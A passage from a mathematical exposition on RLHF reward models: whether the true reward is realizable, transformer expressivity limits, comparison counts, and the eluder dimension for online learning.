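| Wrong, polite | 0 | 0.25 |
| Correct, rude | 1 | 1.25 |
| Correct, polite | 2 | 1.75 |

Every reward in this class adds the same amount for politeness whether the answer is correct or wrong. The true reward adds 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so it lies outside the class, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change that. The difference of 1 between the two cases is calculated from four scores, so every reward in the class is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of them.

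With two features and a shift, the class fills only a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional space, and that slice has zero volume. By the same dimension count, the head on 4,096 features left out almost every reward. For a single prompt and $d$ features, this happens once there are more than $d+1$ responses.

A third feature, equal to 1 when the response is both correct and polite, would fix the example, and a network with trainable features could learn it. But the dimension argument also applies to trainable networks. Suppose a network has $p$ weights and scores $m$ responses to one prompt. Subtracting the score of a reference response from the others removes the shift, so each setting of the weights gives a point in $\mathbb R^{m-1}$. Assume that on any bounded set of weights, the scores change by at most a constant times the change in the weights. This holds for smooth networks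 and for those built from common piecewise-linear units.

Now cut a ball of weight settings into cubes of side $h$. There are about $h^{-p}$ of them, up to a constant. The points that come from one cube lie within a constant times $h$ of one another, so they fit in a region of volume about $h^{m-1}$. The reachable points therefore have total volume at most

$$C\,h^{-p}\,h^{m-1}=C\,h^{\,m-1-p},$$

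where $C$ depends on the network and the ball but not on $h$. If $p<m-1$, this goes to zero as $h$ shrinks, so the reachable set has volume zero. The same is true for every ball, and hence for all weight settings together. This is the easy case of Sard's theorem, which *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) uses in the same way to bound how many next-token distributions a model with a given number of parameters can fit.

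Short responses are enough to reach this regime. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses and 125 trillion three-token responses. A reward model with 7 billion trainable weights therefore leaves out almost every reward on the three-token responses to a single prompt.

### Near misses

*Next-token prediction capacity* warns that the reachable set in its Sard's theorem argument may have measure zero and yet be dense. For example, a model with one weight $t$ might give two responses the scores $\sin t$ and $\sin(\sqrt2\,t)$, measured relative to a third. As $t$ runs over all real numbers, the pair traces a curve that has zero area but passes arbitrarily close to every point of the square $[-1,1]^2$. The model can therefore approximate every reward in the square to any positive tolerance, even though almost none of them are exactly realizable.

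The trick requires an unbounded weight and unlimited precision. If the weights are bounded, the set of rewards the model can represent is closed, so any reward outside it is a positive distance away, though that distance could be tiny.

Counting bits gives a more useful answer. If each weight has $b$ bits, the network can represent at most $2^{bp}$ functions. Suppose that all rewards, relative to the reference response, lie between $-1$ and 1. The reward vectors within 0.1 of a given function at every response make up at most $0.1^{m-1}$ of the possibilities. The fraction of reward vectors that some function in the class matches to within 0.1 is therefore at most

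$$2^{bp}\times 10^{-(m-1)} .$$

With 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the first factor is about $10^{34\text{ billion}}$. For three-token responses, the second factor is about $10^{-125\text{ trillion}}$. So approximate realizability also fails for nearly every conceivable reward at a tolerance of 5% of the whole range.

For most of what annotators care about, human preferences probably aren't random: people score similar responses similarly, and they respond to properties such as accuracy and tone that take far fewer than 125 trillion numbers to describe. But if $r^*$ is close to the class because language models capture this simple structure, then realizability is a substantive claim about human preferences rather than an empty one, and it could be false for some of them.

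The reply also supports only approximate realizability. A real-valued $r^*$ would equal a network's output on every text only by coincidence, even if $r^*$ were very simple. A close approximation is usually enough to predict the labels. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so if some reward in the class matches every true reward difference to within 0.04, its preference probabilities are within one percentage point of the true ones. The theorems above don't establish how close a transformer of a given size comes to a human reward.

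Shi and colleagues say that realizability often fails in practice. Their example of a reward model much smaller than the policy doesn't establish this, because the reward may be easier to represent than the policy, as in the factoring case. They also list reward models that are poor because preference data is limited, but limited data causes estimation error even when $r^*$ is in the class.

### Rewards that take many steps to compute

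A reward with a short description can still be hard for a transformer to represent. A transformer applies the same number of layers to every text, so it may not have enough steps for a calculation that grows longer with its input. Complexity theory makes this precise with circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the yes/no problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length $n$. These circuits use NOT, AND, OR and majority gates, and all but NOT can take any number of inputs. Each $n$ has its own circuit, and the uniform version of the class requires a single algorithm with very little memory to generate all of them.

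Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that transformers fall within uniform TC⁰ if their depth is fixed and their internal numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the input. That is enough precision to point to any position in the text, since 16 bits can index 65,536 tokens. The proof uses the parallelism that makes transformers quick to train. Each layer processes all positions at once, constant-depth circuits can do each layer's arithmetic, and the number of layers doesn't grow with $n$.

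More precision would not obviously help, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to levels of precision well beyond practical use. Less precision makes the limit stricter. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), explains that a fixed number of bits confines transformers to AC⁰, the corresponding class without majority gates, whose circuits cannot even determine whether most of their input bits are 1. The networks in this literature answer yes or no, but they differ little from a reward model. In the survey's version, a linear map turns the last position's vector into a number, as a reward head does, and the network then applies a threshold by rounding that number.

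One example is a reward for tracking a ball under a row of five cups. The ball starts under the first cup, each of the prompt's $n$ lines rearranges the cups, and the prompt asks where the ball ends up. The reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for any other. If the lines are "swap places 1 and 3", "move every cup one place to the right, and the last to the front" and "swap places 4 and 5", the ball goes from place 1 to 3, then 4, then 5. With the last two lines in the opposite order, it ends in place 4. Because the order matters, the network can't get the answer by counting how often each instruction occurs.

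A transformer that scored every such answer correctly could find where each of the five cups ends up, which means composing permutations of five elements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this as its example of a problem that constant-depth transformers cannot solve in a single pass if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to $\log n$. It contains TC⁰, and most complexity theorists expect it to be larger, but nobody has proved this.

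If the conjecture holds, neither exact nor approximate realizability holds here. Suppose some reward in the class were within 0.49 of $r^*$ on every text, after a shift. The right answer would then always outscore the four wrong ones, and a circuit could find it by scoring all five in parallel and comparing the scores. This adds only constant depth, so the circuit would solve the cup problem within TC⁰, which the conjecture rules out.

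Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their limits are asymptotic and leave open what transformers can do at small $n$. For the cup problem, small $n$ may include every case of practical interest. A network could combine neighbouring lines in pairs, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 lines. If each round took two layers, 32 layers would be enough for 65,536 lines. No such shortcut is known for deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of if-then rules, where each deduction may depend on the one before. As the lists grow, a transformer cannot represent a reward for correct answers to that question unless TC⁰ = P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ P is safer than assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, since the second would imply the first. Kolaitis and Sengupta still list the question as open in August 2026.

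The response may also state the ball's position after every line. The reward model can then check all $n$ steps in parallel instead of working through them in sequence, because each check involves only one line and the ball's positions before and after it. The hard cases are a bare answer and a right answer with faulty working that the developer still wants to reward.

Finally, whether a transformer reward model could leave out the true reward $r^*$ depends on whose reward $r^*$ is. An annotator who spends half a minute on a comparison won't have followed 1,000 rearrangements either, so the reward behind her labels probably doesn't depend on the result. The transformer's limit matters more when annotators run code or consult a solver before choosing, or when $r^*$ is the reward that the designers intend.

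### Reward models that write before they score

Some developers use generative reward models, which write an analysis of the response before they judge it. Text of this kind, which a model writes on the way to its answer, is called a chain of thought. The limits above don't apply directly, because Merrill and Sabharwal exclude networks that read their own output. If the network with weights $v$ writes $t$ tokens $z_v(x,a)$ and a reward head then scores the result, the class becomes

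$$\mathcal R_{\text{write}}^{(t)}=\big\{\langle\theta,\phi_v(x,a,z_v(x,a))\rangle:\ (\theta,v)\in\mathbb R^p,\ \|(\theta,v)\|_2\le W\big\}.$$

Each token the network writes adds another pass through all the layers, and later passes can use the earlier tokens. In the cup problem, the network can write the ball's position after each line. Each position depends only on the previous one and the current line, so $n$ short steps replace one long computation.

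How much the class gains depends on $t$. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that transformers can simulate any finite-state machine in a number of steps proportional to $n$. Such a machine reads its input once and is always in one of finitely many states. The cup problem is of this type. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including if-then rules, although Merrill and Sabharwal note that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. These constructions assume idealised attention and a slightly generalised layer normalisation. A very short analysis adds little, because transformers that write only on the order of $\log n$ tokens, at $\log n$ precision, are still confined to TC⁰, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta.

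Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that when a transformer's budget of written tokens is at least proportional to $n$, even a slightly larger budget makes more problems solvable. For example, some transformer can compute a certain 0–1 reward with on the order of $n^{1.01}$ written tokens, but no transformer can compute that reward with on the order of $n$. Unlike the TC⁰ limits, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

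The proof uses the fact that Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, and transformers can simulate each other. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens in at most about $t^3$ steps, and a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing about $t$ tokens. If transformers could solve no more problems with $t^9$ tokens than with $t$, Turing machines could solve no more with $t^9$ steps than with $t^3$, which contradicts a classical theorem. Le and colleagues narrow the gap from the ninth power to any power above one by padding the input with blank symbols. A claim that $r^*$ is in the class of a generative reward model is therefore incomplete unless it states the token budget.

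None of these works studies reward models, so applying them to 0–1 rewards is an inference, though a small one. The inference also assumes that the network always writes the same text for a given input. If the network samples its analysis, the same response can get different scores on different runs, so we have to specify which function the class contains. As with pooled annotators, averaging the scores and averaging the preference probabilities give different results.

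Written reasoning adds computation but not storage. If the reasoning is generated deterministically, each setting of the weights gives one function, so the earlier count of at most $2^{bp}$ functions still holds. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) similarly proves that transformers need on the order of $N$ parameters to memorise some sets of $N$ texts, with or without a chain of thought. (Kajitsuka and Sato's $\sqrt N$ parameter count relies on weights that need more bits as $N$ grows.) If $r^*$ depended on a million arbitrary likes and dislikes, longer reasoning would not bring it into the class.

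### What training finds

All of this concerns what some setting of the weights can represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) says that approximation theory describes what is possible "before training is considered". The lookup-table constructions are an extreme case. They show that suitable weights exist, but they give no reason to think that gradient descent on preference data would find them. A 16-bit weight also cannot store a 1,000-bit number.

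An experiment by Yun and colleagues suggests that training can find a better function when some layers are less expressive. They replaced some of the self-attention layers in BERT, a 12-layer transformer, with convolutions, a simpler operation that cannot distinguish contexts in the way their theorem requires. Replacing one or two of the layers nearest the input made the trained model better at language tasks than the original. Replacing more made the model worse.

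Conversely, a failure in training is weak evidence that the class lacks the target. In the experiments of *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, transformers without written reasoning were right only about 20% of the time in most cases, no better than guessing among five options. That fits the TC⁰ limit, but the limit applies only as $n$ grows. At any fixed length some transformer solves the problem, so the networks may have been too shallow or training may have missed weights that would have worked. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy alone. Similarly, a developer whose reward model gives every answer to the cup problem the same score can't tell the cause from the scores alone.

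## Counting the comparisons a reward class needs

A developer who worries that the class leaves out the true reward can unfreeze more layers, train a bigger network or allow larger weights. Each change adds functions to the class, which makes $r^*\in\mathcal R$ more plausible. But there are then more wrong candidates to rule out, so the guarantee for a given number of comparisons gets weaker.

In the class of all reward functions, every response has its own score to learn. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, recall that estimating $m$ unrelated scores takes at least on the order of $m\log m$ random comparisons. That is feasible for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A preference dataset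 usually compares each response only once, which gives $m/2$ comparisons for $m$ responses. A reward model therefore has to use comparisons of some responses to score others, which is possible only if the class excludes some reward functions in advance.

### Ruling out wrong rewards

Suppose first that $\mathcal R$ is finite. Take a candidate $r$ whose squared error in preference probabilities is at least $\epsilon$ on average over the data distribution. It could still fit the sample better than $r^*$ by luck. To see how likely this is, let $p_r$ and $p_{r^*}$ be the two predicted probabilities for one comparison. The expected square root of the likelihood ratio is

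$$\mathbb E\left[\sqrt{\frac{P_r(y)}{P_{r^*}(y)}}\right]=\sum_{y}\sqrt{P_r(y)\,P_{r^*}(y)}\;\le\;1-\tfrac12\,(p_r-p_{r^*})^2 .$$

Over $N$ independent comparisons, the expected product is at most $(1-\epsilon/2)^N\le e^{-N\epsilon/2}$. By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the probability that $r$ fits at least as well as $r^*$. There are at most $|\mathcal R|$ such candidates, so the probability that any of them does is at most $|\mathcal R|\,e^{-N\epsilon/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

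$$\epsilon=\frac{2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}.$$

If $r^*\in\mathcal R$, the fitted reward fits the data at least as well as $r^*$, so its mean squared error is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Doubling the number of functions in $\mathcal R$ adds only 0.69 to the logarithm of that number, whereas doubling the number of weights doubles the logarithm.

A class with real-valued weights is infinite, so Zhan and colleagues count brackets instead of reward functions. A bracket is a pair of functions, one above the other and at most $\epsilon$ apart, and it contains every preference model that lies between them. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets that together contain the whole class. Their bound uses brackets of width $1/N$, because $N$ errors of that size add up to no more than a constant, and it replaces $\log|\mathcal R|$ with the logarithm of the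 bracketing number.

*LEASE* (2024), a paper on learning from a fixed preference dataset, states the same bound as a total over the $N$ observed comparisons. Its lemma can only hold for rewards that fit the data about as well as $r^*$, although it is worded as if it held for every reward in the class. The same logarithm appears when the learner chooses its own comparisons, as in the online bound of *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025), which also includes a version of the eluder dimension.

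### From 4,096 weights to seven billion

By the earlier count, a network with $p$ weights of 16 bits each can represent at most $2^{16p}$ functions, so $\log|\mathcal R|\le 11.1\,p$. A reward model that scores all responses equally predicts 1/2 for every pair, and its squared error is never more than 0.25. The resulting error bound is therefore informative about training only when it is below 0.25, which requires $N$ to exceed about $8\log|\mathcal R|$.

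| What training may change | Weights | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert$, at most | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/N$ at a million comparisons | Comparisons for a bound below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head only | 4,096 | 45,000 | 0.045 | 360,000 |
| Head and one large layer | 200 million | 2.2 billion | 2,200 | 18 billion |
| Whole network | 7 billion | 78 billion | 78,000 | 620 billion |

For the whole network, the bound requires about 365,000 times the 1.7 million comparisons in Chatbot Arena. For the head, a million comparisons give a bound of 0.09 on the mean squared error, which still allows a typical error of 30 percentage points.

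The table counts settings of the weights, but different settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function. In a network with 32 layers of 11,000 interchangeable units each, removing all these duplicates lowers $\log|\mathcal R|$ by only about 3 million out of 78 billion.

A large reward model may still predict well. The bound gives a sufficient number of comparisons, and developers get useful reward models from far fewer. But someone who argues that $r^*$ is in the class because the network has seven billion trainable weights can't also rely on this theorem, because it gives no guarantee for a class that large at any realistic sample size.

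### The linear head

Counting bits is crude for a linear head, where geometry gives a better answer. For features of length at most $L$ and a head of norm at most $B$, Zhan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the bracketing number at accuracy $1/N$ is of order $d\log(BLN)$. This is about 59,000 for $d=4{,}096$, $BL=2$ and a million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra logarithm by analysing the likelihood directly, without a union bound over candidates. Under their conditions,

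$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\Delta_i\hat r-\Delta_i r^*\big)^2\;\le\; C'\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N},$$

where $C'$ is a constant and $1/\gamma$ plays the same role as $\kappa$, the factor for the flat parts of the logistic curve. The class now contributes 4,096 instead of 45,000 or 59,000.

Even so, a guarantee about the policy can require a lot of data. With a coverage coefficient of 2, reward differences of up to 4, a target shortfall of half a point and the unspecified constants set to 1, Zhan and colleagues' bound requires nearly 5 billion comparisons. Replacing the bracketing term with $d$ reduces this to about 210 million. Most of that comes from $\kappa^2$, which is about 3,200 here.

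Some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues show that for some feature map, every method has a shortfall of at least order $\sqrt{d/N}$ on some problem with bounded coverage. Individual problems can be much easier. Chen and Tan also assume a linear reward, and their algorithm's shortfall decreases exponentially in $N$ divided by a hardness parameter. That parameter depends on how far each response falls below the best one, so the result helps most when the best response is clearly better than the others.

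### Smoothness instead of membership

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes that $r^*$ is smooth, not that some network equals it. The paper models a prompt as a point $s$ in the cube $[0,1]^d$ and the possible responses as a fixed, finite set of actions. For each action, the reward has smoothness $\beta$ as a function of $s$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.) Smoothness 2 roughly means that the second derivatives are bounded.

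A larger network can approximate a smooth reward more closely, but it also has more ways to fit noise. Luo and colleagues split the error into these two parts and choose the network's size to balance them. The squared reward error, summed over actions and averaged over prompts, is then at most of order

$$d^{\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1}(\log N)^2\,N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

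With a million comparisons and $\beta=2$, the factor $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ is about 0.14 for $d=10$ and 0.99 for $d=4{,}096$. Halving this factor takes 128 times as much data for $d=10$ and about $10^{617}$ times as much for $d=4{,}096$. The reward would need a smoothness $\beta$ of about 819 for the exponent at $d=4{,}096$ to match the one at $d=10$.

By comparison, Luo and colleagues note that if the class contains $r^*$, the error scales as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ for a well-designed network. This rate is about 0.004 at a million comparisons, so realizability greatly reduces the error if it holds.

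These factors describe how fast the bound improves, but the bound itself is much larger. For $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, the theorem multiplies 0.14 by about 15 million, before including the constants that depend on the comparison model and the data. It also prescribes a network about a million units wide and 290,000 layers deep. The result is best read as describing what happens as $N$ grows, since it gives no useful bound for a dataset of this size.

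A bound on reward error gives a weaker bound on regret, which is the average reward lost by choosing the response that $\hat r$ rates highest. Without further assumptions, regret is bounded by the cube root of the squared error, so a squared error of 0.14 gives a bound of 0.52. The exponent improves from 1/3 towards 1 if, on most prompts, annotators clearly prefer the best response to each alternative. Luo and colleagues call this a margin condition.

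### Their simulation

Luo and colleagues tested the balance between the two errors on synthetic comparisons. They drew prompts uniformly from $[0,1]^{10}$, with two possible responses whose rewards were

$$r^*(s,a_1)=2\sin\!\big(4\,w^\top\phi(s)\big),\qquad r^*(s,a_0)=-r^*(s,a_1),$$

where $\phi(s)$ takes the sine of each coordinate and $w$ is a random vector. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each configuration 50 times. Regret first fell as the networks grew, then rose again for the largest. In between, a broad range of sizes did about equally well.

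This fits the theory, although very deep plain networks are also harder to optimise, which could explain part of the rise. The wide flat region is more encouraging for practice than the bound, because a developer could pick a reasonable size without knowing how smooth the reward is. But the simulated reward depends on the ten coordinates only through one number, $w^\top\phi(s)$. A reward that depended on all ten in unrelated ways could be much harder to learn.

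In a second experiment, they kept one network size and made the labels for 10% to 80% of the training comparisons ambiguous by redrawing their preference probabilities from between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret was higher and more variable when more of the labels were ambiguous. The number of comparisons alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a reward model can learn from a dataset.

### What the theorem leaves out

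The theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It doesn't cover transformers. It also assumes that prompts have a continuous probability density, whereas texts form a finite set of separate points.

The finite set of actions is a bigger obstacle. Luo and colleagues require the comparisons to connect the actions well enough, which they measure with the second-smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ of a matrix of comparison frequencies. Their bound is proportional to $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and inversely proportional to a lower limit on $\lambda_2$. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to 2 and one of them is zero, so $\lambda_2$ is at most $2/(|\mathcal A|-1)$. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as $|\mathcal A|^{3/2}$. With 1,000 possible responses, $\sqrt{|\mathcal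 A|}$ and $\lambda_2$ together contribute a factor of at least about 16,000, and a language model has far more possible responses.

### Low-dimensional inputs and rewards

A vector of 4,096 features may vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways. A point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates in space, but two are enough to locate it on the sheet. The number of coordinates needed is the intrinsic dimension $k$. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface of this kind. Luo and colleagues cite work on low-dimensional data from outside preference learning, by Jiao and colleagues for neural networks and by Havrilla and Liao for transformers.

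If $k$ could replace $d$ in the rate of Luo and colleagues, the rate factor at a million comparisons and $\beta=2$ would be 0.32 for $k=20$, 0.60 for $k=50$ and 0.77 for $k=100$. So a "low" dimension has to mean a few dozen at most. Even at a dimension of 100, far below 4,096, halving the factor would take about $10^{16}$ times as much data.

The reward can also be simpler than its inputs. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study a model in which the inputs fill all $d$ dimensions but the reward $r^*(x)=\sigma_*(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$ depends on only one hidden direction, $\theta^*$. Their network first learns the direction, then fits the last layer. The reward in the simulation by Luo and colleagues has nearly the same form. If human preferences had this form, accuracy, tone, length and everything else annotators care about would combine into one weighted sum before any nonlinearity.

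### Bounding norms instead of counting weights

Another way to measure a class is to ask how well it can fit pure noise. For each comparison in the sample, flip a coin to get a sign $s_i=\pm1$, then find the reward in the class whose losses $\ell_i(r)$ line up best with the signs. The average result is the Rademacher complexity,

$$\mathfrak R_N=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,\ell_i(r)\Big].$$

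*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss by $2\mathfrak R_N$, where $\mathfrak R_N$ is the complexity term, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$. The number of weights doesn't appear in this bound, so a huge network could have a small $\mathfrak R_N$ if its functions vary little.

For a linear head, $\mathfrak R_N\le 2BL/\sqrt N$ whatever the number of features. With $BL=2$, a million comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the typical error in preference probability is at most about 12 percentage points, compared with 30 from counting bits. This improvement depends on the norm bound, and with $BL=2$ the head can't predict any preference above 98.2%, as shown earlier. The better guarantee therefore applies to a class that is more likely to exclude $r^*$.

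For deep networks, standard norm-based bounds multiply the factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of 32 layers can double distances, the product is about 4 billion, and $N$ would have to grow with the square of that product to compensate. A developer could instead limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights from the checkpoint. That might give a much smaller bound, but realizability would then require that weights within that distance of the checkpoint can represent $r^*$, which is a much stronger assumption than that some transformer of this size can.

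### Starting from a known embedding

Sun and colleagues analyse a small fully connected network on top of a fixed embedding $\Psi$, which maps each prompt $x$ and response $a$ to a point in $[0,1]^d$. They assume $r^*(x,a)=g(\Psi(x,a))$ for some unknown function $g$. This is weaker than assuming a linear head, because $g$ can be nonlinear.

Taken alone, the assumption may rule out almost nothing, because some $g$ will always reproduce $r^*$ if the embedding gives every text a different point. The restriction comes from also requiring preferences to vary smoothly with the embedding. For example, two answers to an arithmetic question that differ in one digit may have almost the same embedding even though only one is right, and $g$ would then have to change abruptly between them.

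Their bound on the error in predicted preferences depends on the embedding dimension through the factor

$$N^{-\frac{(1+a)\beta}{(1+a)\beta+d}},$$

where $a$ is a regularity constant. With $a=1$, $\beta=2$ and a million comparisons, this is about 0.02 for $d=10$ but 0.99 for $d=4{,}096$. The theorem also requires training to end close enough to the lowest loss in the class. So freezing the transformer removes its billions of weights from the count, but the embedding still has to be small or the reward very smooth.

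### A bound without class complexity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Chen and colleagues discussed earlier, claim to avoid the problem entirely in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their abstract describes an analysis for general reward functions that doesn't restrict the complexity of the class. If that were so, a developer could enlarge the network until it surely contained $r^*$ without needing more comparisons.

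Their proof relies on linearisation. Let $\theta$ now stand for all $p$ trainable weights, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the $i$-th reward difference with respect to them, evaluated at the true weights $\theta^*$. Near $\theta^*$,

$$\Delta_i r_\theta\approx\Delta_i r_{\theta^*}+g_i^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The network then behaves like a linear model with $p$ features, the entries of $g_i$. In the linear case without regularisation, the bound is of order

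$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\;\lesssim\;\frac1\zeta\sqrt{\frac{p+\log(1/\delta)}{N}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_ig_i^\top,$$

where $\zeta$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range. This has the same form as the bound of Zhu and colleagues, with the number of trainable weights in place of the number of features. For seven billion weights and a million comparisons, the square root is about 84, and dividing by $\zeta$ makes it at least four times larger.

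The theorem also needs the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ to be positive. Chen and colleagues state that if it is zero, "the given bound is empty". $\Sigma$ is a sum of $N$ matrices of rank one, so its rank is at most $N$. With fewer comparisons than weights, some eigenvalue must be zero. A model with seven billion weights would therefore need at least seven billion comparisons for the bound to apply.

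For a standard transformer with all its weights trainable, no number of comparisons is enough. An attention layer applies two linear maps in succession, the value and output matrices. Multiplying the first by any positive number and dividing the second by the same number leaves all scores unchanged. The derivative of the score along this rescaling is therefore zero for every text, so $\Sigma$ has a zero eigenvalue however much data the developer collects. The rescaling also means that $\theta^*$ is not unique, even when the reward itself is well determined.

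The theorem does restrict the class in other ways, by assuming that $\theta^*$ lies in a ball of radius $B$ and that the reward's first and second derivatives with respect to the weights are bounded. With $p$ weights, the ball and the bounded gradients limit the class's complexity, because the logarithm of its covering number at accuracy $\epsilon$ is of order $p\log(1/\epsilon)$. For nonlinear rewards, $B$ must also be small enough to control the error from linearising, and $N$ must exceed a threshold that grows at least as fast as $p^2$ when the other constants stay fixed.

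Their main experiment is small enough for these conditions to be plausible. It uses a reward model with 84 weights for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and takes the labels from the simulator's own reward. After training on 100 comparisons, the model agreed with 73% of 10,000 preferences. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, while choosing the 50 to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. This is good evidence that the choice of comparisons matters. But for a model with seven billion weights, $\Sigma$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the smallest eigenvalue is hard in high dimensions.

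Chen and colleagues improve on Zhu and colleagues' earlier bound for nonlinear rewards, which leaves a constant error even with unlimited data. For a fixed network that meets the conditions, the new bound goes to zero as $N$ grows. It still assumes realizability, and they leave open whether any meaningful bound holds when the true parameters lie outside the class.

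## Applying the eluder dimension to neural reward models

Most bounds in the previous section assume that the comparisons come from one fixed distribution. In online RLHF, the responses come from the policy being trained, which favours those that the current reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. Each round can therefore produce responses unlike any earlier ones, so a small average error on past comparisons does not guarantee accuracy on the next round's.

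An online guarantee has to limit how often a learner can be wrong about a new input after fitting all the earlier ones. Covering numbers don't help much, because they ignore the order in which the learner meets the inputs. The eluder dimension accounts for order. For a given class of functions, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the learner can still be wrong about each input after fitting all the earlier ones.

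### The definition and a short example

Russo and Van Roy introduced the measure in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013). Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a version that is never larger and works for the same proofs. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues mentioned earlier.) Write $z$ for a prompt and response together, and fix an accuracy $\epsilon$. The eluder dimension $d_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon)$ is the largest $m$ for which there are a reward $r^\circ\in\mathcal R$, inputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m\in\mathcal R$ such that, for every $i$,

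$$|r_i(z_i)-r^\circ(z_i)|>\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\big(r_i(z_j)-r^\circ(z_j)\big)^2\le\epsilon^2 .$$

(Strictly, it is the largest such $m$ over all accuracies of $\epsilon$ or coarser.) Here $r^\circ$ stands for the true reward. The right-hand condition requires $r_i$ to fit all the earlier inputs, and the left-hand condition requires it to be wrong about the new input.

Suppose a response can have 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. Each reward in the class gives 1 to responses of at least some minimum length and 0 to shorter ones, except for one reward that is always 0, which is the true one. Let $\epsilon=0.5$, and suppose for now that the learner sees true scores instead of comparisons.

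| Step | Length of the new response | A reward that fits all earlier steps | Its score for the new response | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 1 from 100 words up | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 words | 1 from 200 words up | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 words | 1 from 300 words up | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 words | 1 from 400 words up | 1 | 0 |

Each true score rules out only one wrong reward, so the learner can be wrong four times. A fifth error is impossible, because a reward that matches the true score on an input to within $\epsilon$ can't be off by more than $\epsilon$ when that input is repeated. The eluder dimension is therefore 4, and with 1,000 possible lengths it would be 1,000. If the inputs came in the opposite order, a score of 0 for the 400-word response would rule out all the wrong rewards at once, but the eluder dimension is defined by the worst order.

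### How surprises add up to regret

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm in which the eluder dimension limits how many comparisons annotators must make. The algorithm keeps a set of reward functions that fit the annotators' answers so far. To score a new response, it checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on it. If they do, it uses the score from any one of them. If they don't, it has annotators compare the response with a fixed reference response many times, then discards the functions that don't fit the results. Every response sent to annotators is a surprise in the sense above, so there are at most about $d_E$ of them. The number of repetitions per response also grows in proportion to $d_E$, so the total number of comparisons grows like $d_E^2$.

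Other algorithms bound the regret, here the total true reward lost over $T$ rounds by not giving the best response. Suppose that in round $t$, every reward $r$ still in the set satisfies

$$\sum_{s<t}\big(r(z_s)-r^*(z_s)\big)^2\le\rho ,$$

where $z_s$ is the response from round $s$ and $\rho$ grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. An optimistic algorithm finds the reward $r_t$ in the set that promises the highest score, then generates the response $z_t$ with that score. If $r^*$ is in the set, $r_t(z_t)$ is at least the best true score. The regret in this round is then at most $r_t(z_t)-r^*(z_t)$, the amount by which $r_t$ overrates $z_t$.

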